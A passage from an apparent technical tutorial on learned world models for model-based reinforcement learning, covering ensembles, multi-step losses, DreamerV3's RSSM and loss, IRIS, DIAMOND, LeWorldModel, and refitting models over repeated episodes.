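The common way to detect where data is missing is to train several networks on the same task and compare their predictions. Chua and colleagues used five probabilistic networks, which each predict a mean and a variance, and called them a probabilistic ensemble. Each network started from different random weights and trained on its own resample of the data, made by drawing N times at random with replacement from the N records. A resample leaves out about 37% of the records and repeats others. The networks agree where records are plentiful because they all have to fit the same outcomes, but their predictions diverge where there are no records because the loss doesn't constrain them there.

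*Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* and other recent work combine the networks' outputs with a standard formula:

total variance = average predicted variance + variance of the predicted means

The first term estimates the randomness and the second the effect of missing data. With three networks and illustrative numbers for the cart starting from rest:

| Push | Predicted means | Average | Average predicted variance | Variance of the means |
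|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (often recorded) | 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.0004 | 0.00007 |
| 4 (never recorded) | 1.1, 1.5, 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.0004 | 0.107 |

For the strong push, nearly all the uncertainty comes from disagreement, so more data would help.

Chua and colleagues compared four kinds of transition model on four simulated tasks. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except cart-pole. Single probabilistic networks and ensembles of ordinary networks did nearly as well, and a single ordinary network came last. The choice of model mattered more than the method of propagating uncertainty during planning.

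The probabilistic ensemble is still the usual choice when the agent receives the state as a list of numbers, according to *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026). Newer methods mostly vary the details. For example, *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains 100 Gaussian networks and draws a smaller working ensemble from them. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) uses the model only where the networks' disagreement is below a threshold, and other methods subtract the disagreement from the reward. For models that predict a learned summary of images, Berger and colleagues found disagreement reliable for a single step but not over long rollouts.

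Disagreement within an ensemble is a good guide to where the model is likely to be wrong, but a poor measure of the size of its errors. Singh tested this on the follow-up to the Robotic World Model, which uses an ensemble of five. Over 100-step rollouts, the rank correlation between disagreement and actual error was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. If the disagreement were a correct standard deviation, about 68% of the errors would fall within it, but only 16% did at one step and 4.6% over 100 steps.

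Part of the reason is that the five members shared most of one network, so 89% of each member's weights were identical to the others'. The released code also fed the average of the five predictions back to all of them at every step, which kept their differences from growing. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised the 100-step figure from 4.6% to 33%. Separately trained networks also did better, but still not well enough. This evidence comes from one robot with one gait.

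Even fully separate networks can make the same mistake. For example, if the state leaves out a load on the cart, all five networks will predict the same wrong velocity with high confidence.

### One-step and multi-step training

So far, every training prediction has started from a recorded state. This is one-step training, also known as teacher forcing. In use, however, the model has to continue from its own predictions, which contain errors. Multi-step training imitates this: starting from a recorded state, the model predicts the next state, takes that prediction as its new input along with the next recorded action, and so on for h steps. The loss is a weighted sum of the errors,

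loss = α₁ × (error after 1 step)² + … + αₕ × (error after h steps)²

and training adjusts the weights of the network through the whole chain of predictions.

Multi-step training is not better for long rollouts when the model can represent the true dynamics. Wang and colleagues generated data from x' = 0.9x + noise. One-step training estimated the coefficient as 0.9001 and eight-step training as 0.8930. Over 16 steps, both estimates and the true coefficient had mean squared errors of about 5.1, because the noise accumulates. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that for linear systems whose full state is visible, one-step training makes the most efficient use of large amounts of data. A multi-step loss compares predictions with outcomes that contain several steps of noise, so each comparison is less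 informative.

The case for multi-step training is stronger when the sensors are noisy or the state is incomplete. *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (Benechehab, Thomas et al., 2024) studies a system s' = θs that the agent sees through a noisy sensor. If θ = 0.9, the starting state is 1, and the sensor reads 0.05 too high after each step, then the sensor reads 0.95 after one step, so the one-step estimate of θ is 0.95. After two steps, the true state is 0.81 and the sensor reads 0.86, so the estimate is √0.86 ≈ 0.927, with about half the error. One-step estimates are more accurate when the state shrinks quickly, because little of the signal remains after two steps. At θ = 0.3, the one-step estimate is 0.35 and the two-step estimate is 0.37. In the paper's simulations, a loss that weighted both steps equally gave estimates that varied less than one-step estimates,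 with no noticeable bias.

Somalwar and colleagues show that the ordering reverses for linear systems with part of the state hidden. With unlimited data, the multi-step loss then gives predictions at least as accurate as the one-step loss does. A better state may help more than a better loss, though. Wang and colleagues trained networks to predict a rotating point from one noisy coordinate. Networks that received only the latest reading had a squared error of 0.778 when predicting 16 steps ahead. For networks that received the last eight readings, the error was 0.056, even with one-step training.

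Neural networks never match the true dynamics exactly, and in Singh's tests multi-step training made long predictions much more accurate. Singh used ten 20-second episodes from the ANYmal robot, training models on eight and testing them on the other two, until every episode had served as a test. After 368 steps, a little over seven seconds, models trained only to predict the next step had an average error 5.9 times that of models trained on their own eight-step rollouts. In one test, the one-step model did worse than always predicting the average state. The one-step models were slightly more accurate at predicting one step ahead, though not consistently across episodes.

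Longer training rollouts take proportionally more computation. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), rollouts of three to five steps worked best, even though the planner looked 50 or more steps ahead. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes another problem, which is that recorded actions stop matching the predicted states. Suppose a recorded robot closes its hand around a cup, but the model has predicted that the cup is three centimetres to the left. The recorded outcome still shows the hand lifting the cup, so the model learns that a hand can lift a cup it isn't touching. Many recent models therefore use both losses. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds them together with fixed weights, and *DREAMSTEER* (2026) alternates between them during training.

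### Testing on whole episodes

A transition model has to be tested on whole episodes held out from training, as Nagabandi and colleagues did. Most supervised learning holds out a random tenth of the records instead, but at 100 records a second, the records just before and after a test record are nearly identical to it and are probably in the training set. A model that only looked up the most similar training record would score very well on such a test. In one of Singh's models, the one-step error was 0.075 on the training episodes and 0.12 on two held-out episodes.

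Nagabandi and colleagues also measured errors over many steps, feeding the model its own predictions along with the recorded actions. Moerland and colleagues make the more general point that one-step error is probably a poor measure of a model's quality if the model is meant to plan several steps ahead.

Mistakes in the records can do as much harm as mistakes in the model. The data released with the Robotic World Model did not mark where each episode ended, so 352 of the 9,961 training sequences joined the end of one episode to the start of another, as if the robot had jumped back to its starting position. Singh found no measurable harm from this. However, the released evaluation code also paired each state with the action from one row too early, which raised the one-step error by 55%.

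### Rewards and endings

The reward predictor is trained on the same records, with the reward as the target. Often it is one extra output of the dynamics network, as in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, where each network predicts a single Gaussian over the next state and reward. In some tasks the reward is a known formula, such as the robot's forward speed, and doesn't need to be learned. Nagabandi and colleagues assumed a known reward function.

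A predictor of episode endings outputs a probability p that the episode ends at the current step. Its loss is −log p if the episode ended and −log(1 − p) otherwise, so minimizing it is again maximum likelihood estimation. Endings are rare, which makes accuracy a misleading measure. If a robot falls once in a thousand steps, a predictor that always predicts "no fall" is right 99.9% of the time but useless for avoiding falls. A predictor trained on the ANYmal data above, which contain no marked endings, can only learn that episodes never end.

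The records should also distinguish a fall from a time limit. Many simulated tasks stop after 1,000 steps regardless of what the robot is doing. If the records mark this as an ending, the predictor learns that a robot running well may stop earning rewards at any moment, so running well looks less valuable in the model than it is.

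## What if the agent sees only images?

A camera gives the agent pixels, not positions and velocities. Like the photograph of the ball, a single frame is not a state, and stacking recent frames helps only if the missing information was visible a short time ago. In one task from Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues' *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018), the camera is fixed and the cart can roll out of the picture, so the agent has to remember how the cart left to predict where it will reappear.

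A network can learn to predict the next frame from past frames and actions, and some early robotics systems worked this way, according to the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). But this takes a lot of computation, because even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. A planner that compares 1,000 candidate sequences of 12 actions would have to generate 12,000 images, or about 147 million numbers, before the agent's first move.

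A loss that counts every pixel equally is also a poor measure of whether the network captures what matters. If the ball in a video game covers four of the image's 4,096 pixels, a network that erases the ball still gets 99.9% of the pixels right.

### A transition function between summaries

When the agent sees only images, the model usually includes an encoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers called the latent state. The transition function then predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. If the model also predicts rewards from latent states, a planner never has to generate an image, which makes planning faster. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020) identifies this speed as the main advantage of PlaNet, the agent in Hafner and Lillicrap's paper.

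The model now produces both the prediction and the target, whereas before the environment supplied the next state as the target. This means the model can have zero prediction error and still be useless, for example if the encoder outputs zeros for every image and the transition function always predicts zeros. Researchers call this collapse, and every method below needs some way to prevent it.

### The recurrent state-space model

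PlaNet introduced a design that the later Dreamer agents kept, the recurrent state-space model or RSSM. It splits the latent state into a memory h, which has no randomness of its own, and a random part z. At each time step t, the model does four things:

1. It updates the memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). A recurrent network combines the old memory, the last value of z and the last action.
2. It makes a guess: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ). From the memory alone, a small network outputs probabilities for what the new image will contain.
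3. It corrects the guess: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ). The encoder combines the memory with the actual image oₜ.
4. It makes predictions from hₜ and zₜ: the image, the reward rₜ, and a flag cₜ that is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends.

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". Steps 2 and 3 resemble a Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking aircraft by radar, which predicts a position and then adjusts it using the next reading.

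Hafner and colleagues found that planning worked well only when the model had both deterministic and random parts. A purely deterministic network predicts a single future, and a planner can easily exploit its mistakes. With only random parts, the information that the cart left the picture on the right would have to survive a new random draw at every step. Training could in theory shrink that randomness to zero where memory matters, but it often doesn't. The design also forces everything the model learns from an image through the draw of z, so the model cannot copy the image directly into its reconstruction.

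PlaNet drew z from a Gaussian, but Dreamer agents since DreamerV2 have used categorical variables, each with a fixed set of possible values (64 in the default DreamerV3). *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) lists this switch among the key changes that took DreamerV2 past human scores on Atari games. One likely advantage is that categories can represent two separate outcomes, which a single Gaussian cannot.

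### The loss

DreamerV3 is the subject of Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues' *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which appeared in *Nature* in 2025. It trains all these networks together with one loss, summed over the steps of a recorded sequence:

loss = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q) ‖ p ])
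L_rep = max(1, KL[ q ‖ sg(p) ])

In the last two lines, p is the guess and q is the corrected distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly p predicts q. It is zero if the two are identical. If q puts all its probability on one value, the divergence is −ln of the probability p gives that value. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats whatever is inside the brackets as fixed.

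L_pred is the maximum-likelihood loss for the image, the reward and the continuation flag. It makes the latent state informative, because the decoder can't reconstruct a ball that the latent state doesn't encode.

L_dyn and L_rep have the same value but adjust different networks. L_dyn trains the transition function by moving its guess towards the corrected distribution, which is held fixed. L_rep holds the guess fixed and moves the corrected distribution towards it, which makes the latent state easier to predict. L_rep has a tenth of the weight of L_dyn because otherwise the model could reduce its errors by simplifying what it records instead of learning the dynamics.

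Rewards and sensor readings vary enormously in size between tasks, so DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with

symlog(y) = sign(y) × ln(|y| + 1)

This turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9. A network that predicts 0 when the true value is 1,000 then has a squared error of about 48 instead of a million. The reward predictor also outputs probabilities over a set of exponentially spaced values, so the size of a reward doesn't affect the size of the training adjustments.

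### Why the divergence has a floor

Without max(1, …), both divergences would be smallest when z contains nothing from the image, because the guess and the corrected value would then always agree. L_pred counteracts this, but its effect can be too weak to prevent it.

Suppose a ball is so small that recording its position in z would reduce the image loss by only 0.05. Because the guess does not predict how the ball will bounce, recording its position would also add 0.8 nats to the divergence. At a weight of 0.1, that increase would add 0.08 to the total loss, more than the 0.05 reduction, so training would remove the ball from the latent state.

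The floor holds both divergence terms constant whenever the divergence at a step is below one nat. The terms then have no influence on training, so the ball stays in the model's state. However, the guess also stops improving once it is within a nat of the corrected value.

Earlier Dreamer agents needed a different weight for each kind of environment. Detailed 3D scenes needed a strong pull towards simplicity, while games in which single pixels matter needed a weak one. With the floor and the small weight on L_rep, Hafner and colleagues used one configuration for more than 150 tasks. When they removed their robustness techniques one at a time on 14 tasks, performance fell most without the changes to the divergence terms.

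A related safeguard mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into every guess and every corrected distribution, so that no outcome has zero probability. If a guess gave zero probability to something that then happened, the divergence would be infinite, and spikes in the divergence had occurred in earlier experiments.

### One recorded sequence, then one imagined sequence

DreamerV3 trains on 16 recorded sequences at a time, each 64 steps long, but a much shorter sequence is enough to show the mechanism. A camera films the cart on the damp track, where a push gives a velocity of 0.5 if the wheels grip or 0.1 if they slip. The agent pushes once, the wheels grip, and the agent then leaves the cart alone. For simplicity, z records only the cart's position.

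| Frame | What the memory covers | Guess | Image shows | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | At rest at 0, one push | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | One push, no movement yet | 0.5 or 0.1, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 4 | One push, then a move of 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The push has not yet moved the cart at frame 2, so nothing in that frame is unexpected. At frame 3, even a perfect model has a divergence of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because the memory contains nothing that distinguishes a grip from a slip. This is below the floor, so it has no effect on training. A badly trained model that gave 0.5 a probability of only 1% would have a divergence of 4.6, and L_dyn would correct it. By frame 4 the memory includes the corrected position, from which the network can work out the speed.

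An imagined sequence has no images after the starting point, and its actions come from the policy instead of the recording. The model updates its memory and makes its guess as before, but it skips the correction and feeds its own draw back into the memory. Starting from frame 2, suppose the draw for frame 3 is 0.1. The memory now includes a move of 0.1, so the guess for frame 4 is 0.19, which fits a cart that has slipped. Another run might draw 0.5 for frame 3 and 0.95 for frame 4.

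The model runs the reward and continuation predictors at every imagined step, but it no longer needs the decoder. DreamerV3 imagines 15 steps at a time and trains its policy on these sequences. The decoder is still useful for inspecting the model, and Hafner and colleagues used it this way for a maze and a four-legged robot. Given five real images and a list of actions, the model predicted the next 45 frames.

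Imagination chains many guesses together, but the loss compares each guess only with the next corrected value. In the PlaNet paper, Hafner and colleagues tried adding a multi-step loss that also trained guesses made several steps ahead. This loss worked entirely in latent space, so it didn't require generating more images. It helped several of their models, but the RSSM did well enough without it.

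### Tokens and transformers

An image can also be compressed into a sequence of tokens, much like a sentence. IRIS, the agent in Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret's *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), represents each 64-by-64 frame with 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512. The encoder produces 16 vectors and replaces each with the nearest entry in a learned table. A frame then takes 144 bits instead of about 98,000.

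A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, takes the tokens and actions from up to 20 time steps and predicts the next frame's tokens one at a time. Each token depends on those before it, which helps keep the parts of a frame consistent. Given a single frame of the game *Kung Fu Master* that showed only the player, the model generated four different continuations with different enemies.

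IRIS avoids collapse by training the encoder and decoder on a separate task, reproducing recorded frames. The transformer's loss does not change the tokens, so it can't make them trivial.

The standard test for agents that see only images is Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 actions, about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. Researchers rescale the scores so that random play gets 0 and a human gets 1. IRIS averaged 1.046 and beat the human in 10 games.

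The 16-token encoder handles small objects poorly. In the game *Alien*, it often erased the player, switched colours and misplaced rewards. A 64-token encoder reproduced these frames correctly. With it, the agent's score rose by 432% in *Bank Heist* and 121% in *Asterix*, but only 36% in *Alien*. The longer token sequences also needed more computation.

### Diffusion models

DIAMOND returns to predicting the frame itself. Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diffusion for World Modeling* that compressing frames into tokens can lose details that matter to the agent. Their model uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. During training, the program adds noise to the real next frame, and a network learns to recover the clean frame from the noisy one, the previous frames and the actions. To predict a frame, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in a few passes.

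One pass is not always enough, because a network trained on squared error outputs the average of the possible frames. In *Boxing*, a single pass blurred the opponent, whose moves are unpredictable, but drew the agent's own boxer sharply, because the model receives the agent's actions. With several passes, the early ones push the image towards one possible outcome and the later ones sharpen it. DIAMOND uses three passes, while IRIS runs its network 16 times to produce 16 tokens.

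Collapse is impossible here because the target is a real image, not the model's own output. On Atari 100k, DIAMOND averaged 1.46, compared with 1.05 for IRIS and 1.10 for DreamerV3. Alonso and colleagues attribute part of the gain to more accurate visual details. In frames that IRIS generated for *Asterix*, an enemy turned into a reward, back into an enemy and then into a reward again. DIAMOND made no such errors in the same comparison and scored 3,699 in that game, against 854 for IRIS.

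The results differ greatly between games, though. In *Bank Heist*, DIAMOND scored 20 and DreamerV3 scored 649. In *Hero*, DreamerV3 scored about twice as much as DIAMOND. On the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the results, DIAMOND scored 0.641, about the same as the 0.636 of STORM, a model with a compressed latent state.

DIAMOND also has little memory, because it receives only a short stack of past frames. Its sharp pictures therefore don't solve the problem of the cart that rolls out of view. A version trained on 87 hours of recorded play from the shooting game *Counter-Strike* could lose track of the scene when the player walked up to a wall, and then generate a new weapon or a different part of the map.

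### Predicting representations without pictures

A joint-embedding model has no decoder. It encodes the current image and the next one, and learns to predict the second encoding from the first and the action. This design is the most prone to collapse, and researchers have tried many ways to prevent it. DINO-WM uses a fixed encoder that other researchers had trained on about 124 million images. PLDM adds six terms to the prediction loss, which makes it hard to tune.

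Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, reduce the defence to one extra term:

loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + 0.1 × SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the squared error of the predicted encoding, which is a list of 192 numbers for each image. The second is a penalty that grows as the distribution of a batch of encodings, Z, departs from a standard bell curve in any direction. This is hard to test directly in 192 dimensions, so the program projects the encodings onto 1,024 random lines and compares the distribution along each line with the bell curve. If every encoding were identical, they would all land on the same point of each line, and the penalty would be large.

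The model learns from recordings of images and actions without any rewards. A planner then encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted final encoding is close to the goal's. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, this method succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 92% for DINO-WM and 78% for PLDM. Planning was up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM because the model encodes each image as one short list of numbers instead of about 200 lists.

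Maes and colleagues report that both rivals did better than their method in Two-Room, a simple task of walking through a door. To test what the encodings contain, they also trained small networks to read physical quantities from them. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, these networks recovered the cube's position accurately (a correlation of 0.997) but could barely recover its rotation (0.06). The rival encodings did little better on rotation.

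Success rates like these depend on the planner as well as the model. In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced LeWorldModel's transition function with the true simulator while keeping its encoder and planner. Success fell from 87.7% to 85.5% in Two-Room but rose from 66.2% to 76.8% in the cube task. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the planner had not tried any action sequence that reached the goal.

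Squared error also brings back the averaging problem. On the damp track, the predicted encoding would lie between the encodings of a cart that gripped and one that slipped, and it might not correspond to any image.

| Model | What it predicts | What prevents collapse | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Next z, and from it the image, reward and continuation | Image loss, with a floor on the divergence | 1.10 on Atari 100k |
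| IRIS | The next frame's 16 tokens | Separate training of the encoder on images | 1.05 on Atari 100k |
| DIAMOND | The next frame | The target is a real frame | 1.46 on Atari 100k |
| LeWorldModel | The next frame's encoding | Penalty on encodings that are not spread out | 96% success in Push-T |

### Should a model reconstruct what it sees?

Reconstruction helps because it ties the latent state to everything in the image, including details whose importance is not yet clear. Learning from rewards alone is slow when they are rare. In DreamerV3's Minecraft task, the agent can earn only 12 main rewards in an episode of up to 36,000 steps, but every step supplies an image to learn from.

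Hafner and colleagues tested this on their 14 tasks with two versions of DreamerV3. In one, the reward and value predictions could no longer shape the latent state, and in the other, the reconstruction could no longer shape it. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction.

The argument against reconstructing images is that most of an image is irrelevant to the task. The decoder has to reproduce details such as the leaves on every tree, so the latent state has to store the information needed to draw them. The image loss also sums errors over thousands of pixels, while the reward contributes a single number. *HarmonyDream* (2023) rebalances the image and reward losses during training and raised DreamerV3's mean human-normalized score on Atari 100k to 1.365. This suggests that the standard loss gives images too much weight, though HarmonyDream still reconstructs them.

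Other researchers have removed the decoder. *MuDreamer* (2024) does this within the Dreamer design, and agents such as MuZero learn a model from rewards and values without reconstructing images. Wang and colleagues conclude in their survey that a world model doesn't have to generate realistic observations if its latent state keeps the information needed for prediction and decisions.

The most direct evidence against reconstruction comes from Maes and colleagues, who added an image loss to LeWorldModel and saw success in Push-T fall from 96% to 86%. The size of the harm is uncertain because they compared the versions on one task with three training runs each, and the runs with the image loss varied widely. But the image loss clearly did not help. A decoder trained afterwards on the original model's encodings could still redraw the scene, so the model had kept the main content without an image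 loss.

These experiments conflict less than they seem to. Hafner and colleagues removed DreamerV3's reconstruction signal without replacing it, so the latent state was shaped only by rewards, values and its own predictability. LeWorldModel instead uses a penalty that keeps encodings spread out. DreamerV3's result therefore shows that a model needs some rich signal besides reward, but not that the signal has to come from reconstructing pixels.

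Whether a detail is irrelevant also depends on the task. Maes and colleagues found that LeWorldModel's prediction error jumped when an object teleported, but rose much less, and not significantly, when an object changed colour. Ignoring colour is an advantage when the task is to push a block, but it could get the player killed in *Asterix*, where a few coloured pixels distinguish an enemy from a reward.

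## Why is the model refitted over many episodes?

A model is most accurate in the states its data cover. But an agent uses the model to find better behaviour, which usually leads it to other states, where the old data are of little help.

Suppose an agent has recorded the cart only at speeds up to 0.5, and the true rule includes a drag that rises steeply with speed:

v' = 0.9v + 0.5a − 0.02v³

At a speed of 0.5 the last term is 0.0025, too small to notice in noisy recordings, so the agent fits v' = 0.9v + 0.5a. Under a constant push of 1, the cart in this model accelerates to a speed of 5, where friction removes the 0.5 that each push adds. The real cart never gets past 2.36. At that speed the missing term is 0.26, about a hundred times as large as it was in the data. On a long track the cart will cover only about half the distance the agent planned.

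A few steps at a speed of 2 would help much more than another thousand slow records, because the extra drag there is 0.16, which is easy to see. The simplest way to get records at that speed is to let the agent carry out its mistaken plan.

This gap between the states in the training data and the states where the agent uses the model is a form of distribution shift. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Training inside a world model fitted to 1,500 recordings of the starting policy gave a success rate of 75.8%. Adding 1,000 more recordings of the same policy raised this to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 recordings of the partly improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%.

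### The loop

The remedy is to keep collecting data as the policy changes:

1. Act in the real environment, at first with random actions or an existing controller.
2. Store every transition in the replay buffer.
3. Fit the model to the buffer.
4. Use the model to improve the plan or policy.
5. Act with the new plan or policy, and go back to step 2.

In the cart example, the second pass adds records at speeds up to 2.36. If the model can represent a curve, as a neural network can, it predicts the true top speed after refitting. The loop can settle once the policy stops reaching new states. Researchers often call programs built this way Dyna-style, after the algorithm Dyna (1991).

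### A guarantee for the loop

Control engineers refitted their models like this long before anyone analysed the practice. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) worked out what refitting gains over fitting once. "Agnostic" means that they did not assume the true system belongs to the family of models the agent can fit.

When the agent fits once, it samples states and actions from a fixed exploration distribution, fits a model and computes a policy π̂ in it. Let J be the expected total discounted cost of a policy, so that lower is better. Then for any other policy π',

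J(π̂) ≤ J(π') + ε_plan + ½(c_π̂ + c_π') × H × ε

Here ε_plan is how far π̂ falls short of π' inside the model, and ε is the model's average prediction error on the exploration data. The factor H = γ × (range of the cost per step)/(1 − γ)² converts errors in single predictions into errors in total cost. The factor c_π is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often policy π visits a pair to how often the pair appears in the exploration data. If a policy spends 20% of its time in a state that makes up 1% of the data, c_π is at least 20.

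The factor c_π' is unavoidable, because an agent can't be expected to match a policy whose states it rarely explores. The problem is c_π̂, because we don't know which policy the model will produce until we have collected the data. For the cart, c_π̂ is infinite because the slow recordings contain no speeds near 2, so the result guarantees nothing.

In Ross and Bagnell's version of the loop, half of each round's new data come from the exploration distribution and half from running the current policy. The agent refits to everything collected so far. For the best policy found over all rounds,

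J(π̂) ≤ J(π') + ε_plan + c_π' × H × (ε_model + ε_regret)

Now ε_plan is an average over the rounds. The term ε_model is the error the best single model in the family would make on all the data, and ε_regret is how much worse the agent's sequence of models did. With a suitable fitting method, ε_regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue.

The factor c_π̂ no longer appears because half the data come from the current policy. The model's error on the states that policy visits can therefore be at most twice its average error on the mixture.

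Take γ = 0.9 and a cost between 0 and 1 per step, which gives H = 90 and a total cost of at most 10. Let the prediction error be 0.01 for both methods, c_π' = 2 and c_π̂ = 50. The bound for fitting once allows π̂ to cost 23.4 more than π', which exceeds the maximum total cost, so a low training error does not rule out a bad policy. The bound for the loop allows a difference of 1.8. In practice the two errors would differ, because the loop's model has to fit more varied data. If no model in the family can fit that data well, the guarantee is weak and the agent needs a better family.

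Ross and Bagnell tested this on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and 4 controls. They fitted linear models and averaged results over 20 repetitions. For hovering, each method collected 100 transitions per round for 50 rounds, or for 100 rounds when the controls acted with a delay that the linear model could not represent. For a harder manoeuvre, flying four circles with the nose pointing at the centre, each method collected 500 transitions per round for 100 rounds. They tried three exploration distributions: points scattered around the desired path, an expert controller's flights, and the same flights with noise added to the controls.

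The loop beat fitting once on every task, whichever of the three distributions was used. In each hovering test, fitting once worked well with only one of the three. The loop eventually hovered better than the expert controller, which relied on a model that was accurate only near the hover position. A model-free method given five times as much data per round still had an average cost of about 15,000 after 100 rounds.

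An earlier version of the loop, which used the expert's flights only in the first round, improved and then stalled. The cart example shows how this can happen. If the agent can fit only a straight line and fast records far outnumber slow ones, the fitted rule is about v' = 0.79v + 0.5a. This is right at top speed, but for a cart coasting at 0.5 it predicts a next velocity of 0.39 instead of 0.45. Keeping exploration data at half the total prevents the fit from neglecting the slow records.

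### How often to refit

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* that DreamerV3 updates its model 25,000 times during 100,000 steps of play on the Atari 100k benchmark. Jiang and colleagues refit their model only once, partway through training, because people have to supervise a real robot and reset its surroundings while it collects data.

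Lu and colleagues tested what happens when refitting stops by freezing the models of five agents halfway through the usual training period. The agents kept playing and improving their policies for one more full period. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, DreamerV3 finished at −19 instead of 1, and DIAMOND at 16.2 instead of 20.8. But Simulus, an agent that predicts image tokens, did better with a frozen model (20.5 against 14.8). Freezing later did not reliably reduce the harm, so refitting explains only part of how well these agents play.

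The accuracy lost by freezing a world model can also grow as training continues. *ObsSpec* (2026) trains a language model to use software tools, and a small world model predicts each tool's output to reduce waiting. A world model frozen after 100 training steps was 4.8 percentage points less accurate at step 200 than one that kept learning, and 9.1 points less accurate at step 500.

Every refit also calls for new planning, though the agent can usually start from its previous policy because the model has changed only slightly.

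### Which records to keep

Old records are still correct even if they come from states the agent no longer visits. They become misleading only when the transition function changes, for example when a motor weakens.

Suppose the agent estimates the cart's push strength by averaging n_old old records and n_new new ones, each with noise of standard deviation σ, and the true strength has changed by M. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the best weight for the old average:

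weight = (σ²/n_new) / (M² + σ²/n_old + σ²/n_new)

With 1,000 old records, 10 new ones and σ = 0.1, the weight on the old records is 99% if nothing has changed, 52% after a change of 0.03 and 2% after a change of 0.25.

They then trained DreamerV3 on a simulated two-legged walker whose motors changed partway through, with five runs per setting. One version learned from its full history and one from only the latest 10,000 transitions. A third kept a more varied sample of past data. The numbers are average returns after the change:

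| What changed | Full history | Latest 10,000 | Varied sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 936 | 735 | 816 |
| Motors drop to half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor fails | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Half strength, on and off | 481 | 290 | 484 |

Fitting the model to recent data worked better than fitting it to the full history only after large, lasting changes. In a separate set of runs, the full history was still better when the motors dropped to 60% strength. Fitting to 10,000 records drawn at random from the whole history did worse than using all of it, whether the change was lasting or on-and-off, so the advantage of recent data did not come from having a smaller buffer.

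A common compromise is to keep two buffers. *ARROW* (2026) gives half its storage to the latest 262,000 observations and half to a uniform sample of everything seen so far. *Simulus* (2025) instead favors records that the model predicts badly when choosing what to replay, and treats each new record as badly predicted until the model has trained on it.

### Continued training or a fresh start

Refitting a table or a linear model from scratch takes very little computation. Neural networks usually continue from their current weights, which saves computation but leaves them influenced by their early data. If an agent samples uniformly from a growing buffer, after 100,000 steps it has drawn a record from step 1,000 about 6.6 times as often as one from step 50,000. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the resulting overfitting to early experience as primacy bias.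 It also describes plasticity loss, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn anything new.

One remedy is to reset some or all of the weights occasionally and keep the buffer, so that the network relearns from a more balanced set of records. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) reports that such resets have improved sample efficiency and final performance. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that plasticity loss was greatest very early in training and that noisy observations made it worse. Much of this evidence concerns networks that estimate values, so it is less certain how much resets help a world model.

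Retraining a large pretrained model from scratch makes no sense, because it would discard the pretraining. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead continues training a video model on new robot recordings, mixing in the model's original dataset so that it does not overfit to the few new recordings.

### Exploration as a choice of data

The loop collects data wherever the current policy happens to go. An agent can also go somewhere because the model needs data there.

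R-max, an algorithm for environments with few states, encourages exploration by assuming that any action tried fewer than m times in a state leads to the highest possible reward forever. For the can-collecting robot, with a top reward of 2 and γ = 0.9, an untried action therefore has an estimated value of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, which is higher than the best policy's value of 16.9. The robot tries the action, and after m attempts R-max replaces the optimistic assumption with probabilities calculated from the counts.

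This thoroughness requires many samples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, R-max needs a number of samples proportional to 1/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) to get within ε of the best policy, while Ross and Bagnell's method needs a number proportional to 1/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴). At ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, with costs between 0 and 1, the first expression is 1,000 times the second. However, their method starts with a good exploration distribution, which R-max doesn't have.

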